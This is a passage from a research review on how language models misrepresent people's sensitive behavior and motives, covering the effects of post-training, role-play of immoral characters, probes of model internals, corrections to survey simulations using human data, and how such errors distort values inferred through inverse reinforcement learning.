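The search is weak evidence for that idea, and Choi and colleagues don't claim to have shown a cause. OLMo was only one of the model families they tested, and the others may have learned from different text. Some search terms were research jargon, such as "education level of alters", where "alters" means a person's contacts. Such phrases would be rare even in text full of stories about friends who pass on rumors. The passages also came from both initial training and post-training data, so the search can't separate the influence of public text from that of post-training.

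## How post-training changes what models say about people

A base model's picture of people comes from text, so it reflects what public writing exaggerates or leaves out. But few people use a base model. Someone who asks a chatbot why people lie gets an answer from a model that has also gone through post-training. Developers design this training to make the model helpful and polite, but it could also change how the model describes people.

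### From good manners to kind descriptions

Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good replies, including some that decline harmful requests. Preference training often follows. The model writes several replies to the same request, a person or another model picks the best one, and training makes similar replies more likely.

In an idealized form of preference training, the new probability of a reply y is proportional to

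p(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here p(y) is the reply's old probability and r(y) is how highly the judges rate it. A larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behavior.

Suppose someone asks a model why a man reported a colleague's fraud. Before preference training, 10% of its replies mention a grudge and 90% mention only decent motives. If the judges' ratings give each decent reply 11 times the weight of a reply that mentions a grudge, the share that mention a grudge falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 11), or 1%. This can happen even if the judges have no opinion about how common grudges are, as long as they find the kinder replies more pleasant to read.

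Facts can't easily correct this shift because nobody can look up the man's motive. A judge can look up how many adults used an illegal drug last year, and can reward an accurate figure even if it is unflattering. If this account is right, preference training should distort what models say about motives more than what they say about published statistics. It can still affect statistics, though. Ji and colleagues (2023) wanted models to be careful with data about disadvantaged groups, and gave as an example an unemployment statistic that they accepted as correct.

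The skew in models' own personality scores grows when someone seems to be judging them. It may not extend to what models say about other people, since a question about how many people cheat doesn't evaluate the model.

### The same experiments, before and after post-training

Researchers can study the effects of post-training by comparing a base model with its post-trained version. The largest such comparison, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), uses Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. The researchers gave the transcripts to models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each response the participants gave.

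Each model's score was its negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the real response, averaged over all responses. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives the real response a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one that always gives it 25% scores 1.39. In almost every pair of a base model and its post-trained version, the base model scored better.

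The differences were small. Binz and colleagues report them as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. The average was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models trained to process images. However, the gap is growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third generation, and 0.16 in version 3.5. The base models kept getting better at predicting people over the generations that Binz and colleagues compared.

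Post-trained models' answers vary less than people's do, but that can't be the only reason these models do worse. If it were, their most likely answer would still match the most common human one, and they would pick the right response at least as often as base models. They picked it less often.

Binz and colleagues report no separate result for sensitive behavior. Their score, like the one Plečko and colleagues used, doesn't show whether a model's errors make people look better than they are.

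The results by type of experiment don't suggest that flattering people is the main problem. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, the average effect was 0.18 for experiments on language and 0.12 for reasoning, but only 0.06 for economic games, which come closest to measuring generosity and honesty. One of the language experiments asked whether "bunkpunk" is an English word, which has nothing to do with making people look good.

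*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compared pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 real human decisions in games that last several rounds, such as bargaining and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Base models won 213 comparisons, 9.7 times as many as post-trained models. Win counts don't show how large the differences were, so this lopsided result is compatible with the small average effect that Binz and colleagues found.

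The paper proposes that post-training makes models predict behavior that people endorse instead of behavior they exhibit, an explanation close to social desirability bias. But people may endorse a move because it is fair or because it is clever, so a model may predict clever play without predicting kindness. The paper also predicts that post-training will help models predict play in simpler games without a history, where players stay closer to theory.

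### Where people agree and where they differ

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, reached a more favorable verdict on post-training. They tested 45 models on 20 datasets that included moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys. For each question, the model had to predict what share of a group chose each answer. The score is

S = 100 × (1 − Σ|P − Q| / Σ|P − U|)

where P stands for the real shares, Q for the predicted ones and U for equal shares for every answer. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than equal shares scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. The table compares large models with their own base versions.

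| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 15.9 | 19.8 |

Among models with fewer than about ten billion parameters, the base versions tended to do better than the post-trained ones. The post-trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored −21.4, far worse than giving every answer an equal share.

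The advantage of the large post-trained models may come partly from how Hu and colleagues collected the predictions. They asked post-trained models to state percentages, but took base models' figures from the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers. Each method suits its type of model, so the comparison is fair to both, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training. The task in Psych-201, by contrast, was to continue a transcript, which is what base models learn to do.

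Post-training improved models' predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them on questions where people differ. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects of the training, which makes models better at following instructions but also concentrates their predictions on fewer answers. For example, if 90% of people choose "yes" and a model predicts 97%, its score is 100 × (1 − 0.14 / 0.8), or 82.5. If only 55% choose "yes" and the model predicts 70%, its score is 100 × (1 − 0.3 / 0.1), or −200.

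Questions about uncommon behavior count as consensus questions because most people answer "no". In the national drug survey, about 8.5% of adults had used an illegal drug other than marijuana. A model that estimated 3% would miss nearly two thirds of them but still score 87 on this scale. Hu and colleagues don't report results for sensitive behavior separately, so good results on consensus questions could hide a serious underestimate of it.

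Other comparisons are less favorable to post-training, or harder to interpret. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* found that instruction tuning changed how evenly models spread their answers to census questions, but didn't generally bring them closer to the real census data. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), base models gave far more invalid responses than instruction-tuned ones, while fewer than 1% of the human responses were invalid. If the invalid responses aren't random, discarding them could make a base model look kinder or harsher than it is.

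### Kinder words about groups

Social scientists tested more directly whether post-training makes descriptions kinder by comparing base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. They asked each model to speak as a member of a group who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a given group. A third of the prompts called for dislike, and the base models wrote something negative in about a third of their replies. The post-trained models did so in about 9%, even with an instruction meant to stop them from adding commentary.

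When the researchers asked for opinions about cargo shorts instead, post-training did not significantly change how negative the replies were. The training had apparently made the models less likely to express dislike of people, but not of clothes.

To test whether this change made the models more accurate, the researchers used a survey in which 1,322 Americans had each chosen four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. They gave the models these respondents' profiles and the same task. The base models' words were more negative than the respondents', and the post-trained models' words were less negative, so post-training had overcorrected the base models' error.

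This is the expected result if public text makes a model's picture of people more negative and post-training makes it more positive. However, the result concerns stereotypes about political parties, and the tone of four words is weak evidence of the models' estimates of how often Democrats or Republicans evade taxes. The researchers also excluded both versions of one of the six models because it failed the task so often.

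### Playing selfish and cruel people

A simulated respondent is a role that the model plays, so it matters whether models can play people who behave badly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this with fictional characters in *Too Good to be Bad*. They gave models a character's profile and a scene, told them to perform the part as an expert actor, and had another model look for lines and actions that didn't fit the character. The test used 200 characters at each of four moral levels.

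| Character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The score starts at 5. Each inconsistency lowers it by 0.5 to 2.5 points, depending on its severity, with a further small deduction for the worst one and a small bonus for longer dialogues. The 0.59-point gap between paragons and villains therefore equals about one extra minor inconsistency per character.

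Most of the drop in scores occurs between flawed but good characters and egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. A respondent who cheats on taxes has more in common with an egoist than with a villain. Models lost the most points for failing to portray traits such as manipulativeness and deceit, and they often replaced scheming with open aggression. Third-person wording, which made some simulated survey answers more realistic, barely changed these scores.

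Yi and colleagues blame safety training but didn't test base models. Jun, Choi and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026). They wrote or adapted profiles of 106 moral and 105 immoral characters, and all five models they tested played the immoral ones worse. The immoral characters scored 0.20 to 0.35 points lower in single interviews, where most scores were between 4.3 and 4.8. They scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower in longer scenes with three characters, where the moral group's average ranged from about 25 to 45.

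They then compared two versions of OLMo 3.1, from just before and just after preference training. Both had already gone through instruction tuning, so neither was a base model. In the table, "immoral" scenes contain two or three immoral characters, and "moral" scenes contain at most one.

| Score | Moral scenes | Immoral scenes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the character, before | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.4 |
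| Fidelity to the character, after | 16.7 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| Average of all three measures, before | 19.7 | 15.4 | 4.3 |
| Average of all three measures, after | 25.4 | 17.8 | 7.6 |

Preference training improved the scenes overall, even those with immoral characters, because the stories were better and the characters seemed more human. But the immoral characters now matched their profiles much less closely. Before preference training, the fidelity gap was too small to distinguish from chance. (Jun and colleagues report 4.53 for the third gap, but their own scores give 4.33.)

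This is some of the clearest evidence that one stage of post-training suppresses bad conduct in a model's portrayal of others. However, it comes from a single model, with GPT-4o as the judge. Jun and colleagues also note that immoral characters may be harder to play for other reasons, since their profiles contain more conflict and harm. The researchers partly restored the suppressed traits without retraining, by changing how the models select words.

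As scenes included more immoral characters, the models still portrayed traits such as extraversion fairly well, but did much worse on goals and moral values. A simulated tax evader might therefore have the right age, job and temperament but give an implausibly decent reason for not reporting income.

### Is the malice missing or withheld?

A model that rarely mentions bad motives may fail to infer them, or it may infer them and leave them out of its answer. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tried to distinguish these two problems by comparing a model's answers with the computations that produced them.

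In their scenario, a physician, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for treatments that patients never received. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities, or a national newspaper. Participants rated twelve statements about why Dr Bauer acted as he did, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements covered each of four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest, and a wish to harm or humiliate.

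Wu and Shi gave this task to Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters, and simulated 200 respondents for each ending. They compared its ratings with those of 867 people from two earlier surveys. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, the model rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did, and his self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower. In all four endings, it rated his wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did. It rated duty higher than people did when he went to the authorities or the press, and about the same when he went to the compliance office.

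When Dr Bauer kept quiet, the model rated him lower than people did on every motive, including duty and concern for others. So it may have idealized the whistleblower because he did the right thing, rather than because it rates people favorably in general.

Other models show much the same pattern. Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and five models from an earlier study all attributed more concern for others to a whistleblower than people did, and less self-interest and desire to harm.

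### Reading the model with a probe

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. Researchers choose the weights so that the score is high when the text has a certain property and low when it doesn't. If the formula also works on new texts, the activations contain information about that property.

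Wu and Shi trained one probe for each motive, using texts about 70 everyday events, such as telling a coach or a landlord about a problem. They wrote four versions of each event, changing only the sentence that gave the person's motive, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing the topic. Volunteers who read the texts agreed with the intended motive in 98% of their judgments.

At the point where Gemma was about to give its rating, Wu and Shi recorded both the probe's score and the rating. To compare them, they converted each to a common scale:

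index = (reading − reading for opposite texts) / (reading for matching texts − reading for opposite texts)

An index of 1 means the model rates a motive as highly as it does for texts that state that motive outright, and 0 means it rates the motive as it does for texts that state the opposite. Duty and the wish to harm count as opposites, as do concern for others and self-interest. If the model's duty ratings average 4.5 for texts about duty and 2.0 for texts about the wish to harm, a duty rating of 3.25 has an index of 0.5. The index can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

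| Motive | Compliance office: probe | Compliance office: rating | Authorities: probe | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For both good motives, the model's rating was well above the probe's reading of its internal state, and the 95% intervals for these differences exclude zero. For both bad motives, the probe readings and the ratings were similarly low. If post-training had taught the model to underreport malice it had inferred, the probe readings for these motives should have been clearly higher than the ratings.

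The probe for the wish to harm could detect the motive when the scenario explicitly stated it. Its reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when a sentence stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague. A sentence that only gave him a reason for resentment raised the reading by 0.24 and the rating's index by 0.20.

A little suppression remains possible. For the wish to harm, the rating was 0.12 to 0.15 below the probe's reading, and the intervals include zero but don't rule out a real difference. A difference of that size would be roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on the six-point scale, too small to fully explain ratings that were about half a point to a full point lower than people's.

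The result for self-interest is less certain. When Wu and Shi added that the two doctors were rivals for a position, the model's self-interest rating rose by 0.50 on the common scale, but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03. The probe may therefore miss self-interest that a text implies but does not state.

Wu and Shi also tested whether changing the model's activations would change its ratings. They took the average difference in activations between texts about a wish to harm and texts about duty, and added about nine tenths of it to the model's activations. The average wish-to-harm rating rose to the human level, and the self-interest rating nearly did. The rating for concern for others, which was already too high, rose further. When they pushed the model away from duty in the same way, its duty rating hardly changed at first and then dropped abruptly. With this method, the model's overly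 high virtue ratings were therefore harder to correct than its overly low malice ratings.

### Motives in the model's own words

A rating scale suggests motives that people might not have thought of themselves. In an earlier study, 201 people explained in their own words why an insurance employee acted as he or she did after discovering that colleagues had misled customers. Wu and Shi gave Gemma the same scenario and had it complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each ending. The table shows how often the answers named a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues.

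| What the employee did | People | Model | Model, after an irrelevant sentence | Model, after a grudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept quiet | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| Told the company | 11.8% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| Told the regulator | 9.3% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Told a newspaper | 16.3% | 1% | 7% | 93% |

The human percentages amount to only 23 of 201 answers, but the model's rate was still far lower, at one mention in 400 completions. When a sentence gave the employee a grudge, the model named the motive in most of its answers. It could evidently connect spite to whistleblowing, but it almost never mentioned spite without a stated reason.

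The model's lack of spite was consistent, but its excess of good motives carried over less consistently. People named duty in 72% to 74% of their answers when the employee told the company or the regulator, while the model did so in 35%. The model named concern for others much more often than people when the employee told the company (87% against 49%), but much less often when he told the regulator (19% against 54%). Adding an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair raised the share of the model's answers that named duty from 35% to 72% when he told the company. The model's mix of good motives therefore seems too unstable to support firm conclusions.

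In this model, then, most of the missing malice doesn't appear to be information that is suppressed just before the output. But the study can't show whether post-training removed it. Wu and Shi also tested the base version of Gemma, but its ratings barely distinguished between texts with opposite motives, so the planned comparison was uninformative. The probe found no more of the wish to harm in the base version than in the post-trained one, which hints that the gap could predate post-training and come from the pretraining text. This evidence is weak because the probe worked in only two of the layers they checked in the base version.

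Wu and Shi could examine the internals of only one model, and they used one main scenario. A linear probe can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. Judging motives is also different from estimating how common a behavior is, so a model that is unlikely to attribute whistleblowing to spite could still estimate accurately how many people evade taxes.

There is also no true answer to compare the models' answers with, because Dr Bauer is fictional. People overestimate how many others will cheat for money, and they may be too quick to see malice in a whistleblower. The study shows that the models are more charitable than people, but not that they are wrong.

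### Using a base rate and condemning it

Models may also treat an uncomfortable fact differently depending on who states it. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a problem about a man and a woman at the same hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, then learned that one of the two people had recently performed surgery and estimated again.

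Bayes' rule gives the correct update. Suppose the man starts with a 60% chance of being the doctor, and that half of doctors but only 5% of nurses perform surgery. If the man performed the surgery, the chance that he is the doctor rises to 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05), or 94%. If the woman performed it, the same calculation gives 87% for her. The remaining difference comes from the base rate, the starting assumption that men are more likely to be doctors.

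Both models gave answers close to those Bayes' rule requires, as people had in earlier research. But when the models judged a person who reasoned this way, they rated that person's competence and morality poorly, and more harshly than people did.

In the surgery problem, this may be less hypocritical than it sounds. In at least 99% of trials, the models answered that no nurses perform surgery. If that were true, anyone who had performed surgery would have to be a doctor, and the base rate would not matter. A person who considered the man more likely than the woman to be a doctor would then be making a mistake.

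Vitali and Banaji didn't test base models, and the problem they used concerns gender and jobs, not sensitive behavior. Still, a model's disapproval of a claim doesn't show that it lacks the statistics behind the claim. A model might correctly answer that about a quarter of American adults used an illegal drug last year, then criticize someone who assumes a one-in-four chance that a new colleague did. A researcher who saw only the criticism could wrongly conclude that the model underestimates drug use.

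## Correcting model estimates with human data

Researchers can use data on how real people answered to correct errors in a model's picture of people, even if they don't know whether the errors come from the training text, post-training or the way software picks answers. Rewording the prompt sometimes helps too, but it doesn't guarantee that the next answer will be right.

Recent models still need correcting. In Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered nearly 300 questions, mostly about opinions, as digital twins of people who took the same surveys. The simulated percentages were off by 12 points on average and more than 15 points on about 28% of the questions. As Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains, each twin had the characteristics of a real respondent and the researchers could weight both samples the same way, so a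 wrong mix of people can't explain the errors.

The errors also went in different directions on related questions. The model somewhat overstated how many Americans worry about the cost of healthcare, but greatly understated how many worry about the price of electricity. So a researcher can't measure the error on one question and subtract it from the model's estimate for another.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

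One remedy is fine-tuning, or training a model further on material for a specific task. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on the World Values Survey, which mostly measures attitudes and values.

Each prompt asks how someone from a particular country would answer a question, and offers lettered options. In Andorra, for example, 15% of people were very interested in politics, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all. The training doesn't teach the model to pick the most common answer. It adjusts the model until its probabilities for the letters come close to these shares, by reducing

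loss = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

where P is the share of people who chose an option and Q is the model's probability for it. Suppose 20% of people say they used an illegal drug last year. The loss is 0.071 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 8%, 0.009 if it gives 15%, and zero if it gives 20%.

Cao and colleagues trained models on data from 46 countries and tested them on new questions, new countries or both. The table shows the average similarity between predicted and real answers for two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match.

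| Version | Before | After | After, with a random country in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.765 | 0.812 | 0.787 |
| Post-trained | 0.613 | 0.823 | 0.786 |

The post-trained version started out much worse than the base version, and fine-tuning closed the gap. But most of the improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country. The model seems to have learned mainly how people's answers are generally distributed, and much less about how countries differ.

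The post-trained model scored about 0.88 on familiar questions in new countries, but only 0.78 on new questions. This is a drawback for sensitive behavior, where researchers would most want help with questions no survey has asked. The survey's questions about religious and ethical values were used only for validation during training, so there are no test results for them. The scores also don't measure the direction of errors. Cao and colleagues advise caution about using models to simulate survey results, even after fine-tuning.

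### Adding the average error back

Statistical rectification leaves the model alone and corrects its estimate instead. It needs human answers to the exact question of interest, from a random sample of the population. The model must also predict the answers of those same people and of the population as a whole. The estimate is

corrected estimate = mean of the model's answers for the whole population + mean of (human answer − model's answer) in the sample

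Suppose a researcher simulates all the adults in a city, and 8% of the simulated adults say they used an illegal drug last year. The researcher then surveys 500 real adults, and 20% say yes. The model's estimate for those same 500 people is 9%, which is 11 points below the survey result. The researcher therefore adds 11 points to the citywide estimate, giving a corrected estimate of 8 + 11 = 19%.

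The corrected estimate of 19% is one point below the survey's own figure of 20%. The model gives 9% for the sample and 8% for the city, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many people with the profile of a drug user. The model contributes only this one-point adjustment, so the corrected estimate would still be 19% if the model had given 39% for the sample and 38% for the city.

The variance of the corrected estimate shows why the human sample sets its precision:

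variance = Var(model's answers) / N + Var(human answer − model's answer) / n

Here N is the number of simulated people and n the number of real ones. Simulating 100,000 people makes the first term almost zero but does not change the second, which shrinks only if the researcher surveys more people or the model predicts individuals better.

Suppose 100 of the 500 people say yes, 45 of their simulated counterparts do, and the two groups overlap in 25 cases. The margin of error around the 19% is then about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the survey alone. Adding the model has made the estimate slightly less precise because the model gets too many individuals wrong.

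A tuned version of the method avoids this by multiplying all the model's answers by a weight between 0 and 1, often written λ. In the example, the best weight is about 0.39, which gives an estimate of 19.6% with a margin of 3.4 points. A survey without the model would need about 540 people to be as precise, so using the model improves precision as much as adding about 40 respondents. Halving the margin would still take about four times as many real people.

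Hullman and colleagues describe a similarly modest gain in real data. Researchers combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, and the resulting estimate was no more precise than one from 11,275 human decisions. Hullman and colleagues ask whether the human answers needed to measure a model's error would have been enough by themselves.

The method also requires that the 500 people represent the city. If drug users are more likely to refuse the survey, the correction will be too small unless the researcher can adjust for the refusals. The model also must not have been trained on the sample's answers, because its errors would then be smaller on the sample than elsewhere.

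### What 100 human answers achieved

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) combined prompting and fine-tuning with rectification. They estimated three averages from US surveys: the calories people reported eating in a day, how people compared their standard of living with their parents', and how they rated the Supreme Court justices' efforts to keep politics out of their decisions. The first is self-reported behavior and the others are opinions. They used GPT-4o mini and three small open models, and corrected each estimate with 100 human answers.

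The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value, which Krsteski and colleagues took to be the average answer in the full survey. An error of 10% in the diet survey would be about 177 calories.

| How the model produced its answers | No correction | Correction with λ = 1 | Correction with tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| Profile plus a persona based on past answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
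| Fine-tuning on earlier rounds of the survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuning on other opinion questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% |

The improvement is large, but little of it comes from the models. The tuned weights averaged 0.15 for the diet question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimate is close to a plain average of the 100 human answers.

The gains in precision were correspondingly small. With tuned weights, using the models improved precision as much as adding 1% to 7% more human respondents on average, and 14% in the best case. With λ = 1, the estimates were less precise than estimates from the 100 human answers alone, a loss equivalent to discarding about a third or more of those answers.

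One reason is that people with the same profile behave differently. Krsteski and colleagues found that reported intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 calories among women aged 66 to 70 with the same ethnicity, similar weights and no special diet. A model is similarly unlikely to predict accurately which of two 22-year-old students uses cocaine.

Correcting the overall average can also worsen the estimate for a particular group. In the diet survey, rectification reduced the fine-tuned models' error for men from 13.9% to 8.7%, but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. A researcher who wants to compare drug use among men and women would need enough human answers from each group.

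Researchers can't use the same answers for both fine-tuning and correction, so they have to divide them. With 1,000 human answers to the diet question, the error was smallest when 200 went to fine-tuning and 800 to correction.

### Predictions made before the survey

A model may do well on a published survey because its training text included the results. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by registering GPT-4.1's predictions on July 8, 2026, before anyone was asked the questions in the Baltimore Area Survey. They built 1,271 simulated respondents from real people's profiles and answers to 258 questions in the previous year's survey. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were not in that survey, on topics such as transport, housing and local businesses, and 1,161 residents later answered the same questions.

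The model predicted fairly well which questions would have higher average answers, with a rank correlation of 0.71. On a scale from 0 to 1, half of its predicted averages were within 0.06 of the real ones. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, but the correlation was higher, at 0.80, for the other twelve. The registered predictions left out some valid answers because of a coding error. Before the researchers fixed this, the correlation for all 22 questions was 0.62.

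Some predictions about behavior were far off. In the simulation, 64% of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, compared with 37.5% of real residents. About 85% of simulated residents said they walked "a few times a week", compared with only 16% of real ones. Real residents walked less, so this error makes them look healthier than they are, but it could also come from the model's tendency to give nearly everyone the same answer. The distribution of simulated answers differed detectably from the human one on 20 of the 22 questions.

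Rare answers were missing here too. All the simulated respondents said they never cycled, although some real residents cycled. Fine-tuning on answers from earlier surveys made the simulated answers more varied but didn't make the averages more accurate.

None of the questions concerned lying, cheating or drug use, so the test can't show whether GPT-4.1 would understate them. But researchers could repeat the test with any survey that adds a question about such conduct.

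### Correcting toward what people admit

Both methods assume the survey answers are true. Suppose the true rate of drug use in the example is 25%, but only 20% of the sample said yes because one user in five denied it.

| Estimate | Figure | Error against the survey | Error against actual conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8% | −12 points | −17 points |
| Corrected with 500 people | 19% | −1 point | −6 points |
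| Corrected with a very large sample | 20% | 0 points | −5 points |

The correction is worth making because it removes 11 of the 17 points of error. But the researcher sees only the third column and would conclude that almost nothing is left to fix. The 95% interval around the 19% runs from about 15% to 23%, which already excludes the true value. Surveying 50,000 people would narrow the margin of error to about 0.4 points, but the estimate would still be five points too low.

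Correction could make an accurate model less accurate. If a model had estimated 25% for both the city and the sample, rectification would subtract five points and return 20%. Fine-tuning would also lower the model's estimate, because the loss is lowest when the model predicts what people admit to.

If the researcher could compare the 500 answers with drug tests or reliable records, the correction would move the model's estimate toward actual drug use rather than admitted use. Randomized response might also reduce the denials, but 500 people would be far too few for a precise estimate.

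If no better measurement is available, the researcher can at least adjust the corrected 19% for a range of denial rates, as with the national survey. The 19% figure implies a true rate of 21% if one user in ten denies use, and 27% if three in ten do. The researcher can't use the model to determine which of these is right.

### Checks for a credible estimate

To estimate a sensitive behavior credibly, researchers must ask the model and the survey respondents the same precise question. They should also register the model, the prompt, the settings and the prediction before they collect the human answers, as Bafna and colleagues did. Otherwise they could try twenty prompts and publish only the one whose prediction happened to match them.

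Researchers should then publish the model's original estimate, the survey's figure and the corrected estimate, with signed errors and margins of error. If the corrected estimate is no more precise than the survey's figure, the survey alone is enough.

Other checks depend on the purpose. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) had four models simulate Europeans' attitudes toward AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest errors for individual respondents, but other models sometimes came closer to the spread of people's answers, so the researchers reject a single overall score. Someone estimating how many people use drugs needs the right total, while someone studying which groups use them most also has to compare the model with people in each group.

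For a question about amounts, such as drinks per week or lies per day, the check has to cover the whole range of answers. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) includes a question about how well "keeps his promises" describes Donald Trump. Of the simulated respondents, 92% chose one of the two middle answers, compared with 43% of the real ones. Errors like this can leave the average unchanged, as in the earlier drinking example.

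Researchers should also check at least some respondents' answers against a test or a record, and use the denial rate they find to adjust the estimate. A denial rate from another population is a weaker substitute.

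## What the error does to values inferred from behavior

An AI system that acts on people's behalf needs some idea of what they want, which it can infer from their behavior. If the system relies on a language model's account of that behavior, any error in the account carries over into the inferred values, and the inference can make it larger.

### Working backward from behavior

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns behavior that maximizes its reward, a number that rates how good an outcome is. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the task as extracting a reward function, a rule that assigns rewards, from optimal behavior.

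Inferring rewards from behavior has no unique solution. If every outcome has a reward of zero, for example, any behavior is optimal. Real people also make mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assumed that people choose better options more often, but not always. They applied this assumption to GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and inferred how much the drivers disliked different kinds of roads and turns. On new trips, the predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72% for a method that predicted the fastest route.

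A common form of this assumption is the noisy-choice rule. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a version in which the probability that someone picks option a is

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(b))

where the sum runs over all the person's options b. R(a) is the reward of option a, or how much the person values it. β is how reliably the person picks what they value most. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best option.

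With only two options, the rule becomes

β × (R(honest) − R(cheat)) = ln(share who are honest / share who cheat)

Suppose all students in an exam have the same values and the same chance to cheat, β is 1, and 30% cheat, about the rate in one large set of die-roll experiments. Honesty's advantage over cheating is then ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the rate in a language model's account is 10%, the inferred advantage is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, which makes the students' preference for honesty look more than two and a half times as strong as it is.

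| Source of the cheating rate | Rate | Inferred advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Actual conduct | 30% | 0.85 |
| Flattering account | 10% | 2.20 |
| What people tend to believe about each other | 44% | 0.24 |
| Simulated sample without any cheats | 0% | infinite |

The error can also understate a value, as the third row shows. If a model repeated common opinion, people would appear to value honesty less than a third as much as they do.

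An error of a given size distorts the inferred advantage more when the behavior is rare. If a model's estimate is 5.5 percentage points too low, the inferred advantage is wrong by 0.22 when the true rate is 50% and by 1.10 when the true rate is 8.5%.

The problem in the last row can occur in practice. In the Baltimore test, every simulated resident said they never cycled, which, taken literally, implies an infinitely strong dislike of cycling. A common fix is to add one imaginary person to each group, but the inferred value then depends on how many people the researcher chose to simulate. With no cheats among 1,000 simulated students, the advantage of honesty is ln(1,001/1), or 6.9, and with 10,000 it is 9.2.

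The error can grow again when someone uses the inferred values to make a prediction. Suppose a school stops checking for phones, which makes cheating more attractive by 1 unit of reward. The true advantage of honesty falls from 0.85 to −0.15, and 54% of students cheat. A system that started from the flattering account calculates that the advantage falls from 2.20 to 1.20 and predicts that 23% will cheat, so its error grows from 20 percentage points to 31.

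All these figures assume β is 1. The cheating rate determines only the product of β and the advantage, so if β were 2, every advantage in the table would be half as large. The flattering account would still exaggerate the preference for honesty by the same factor, as long as the system used the same β in both cases.

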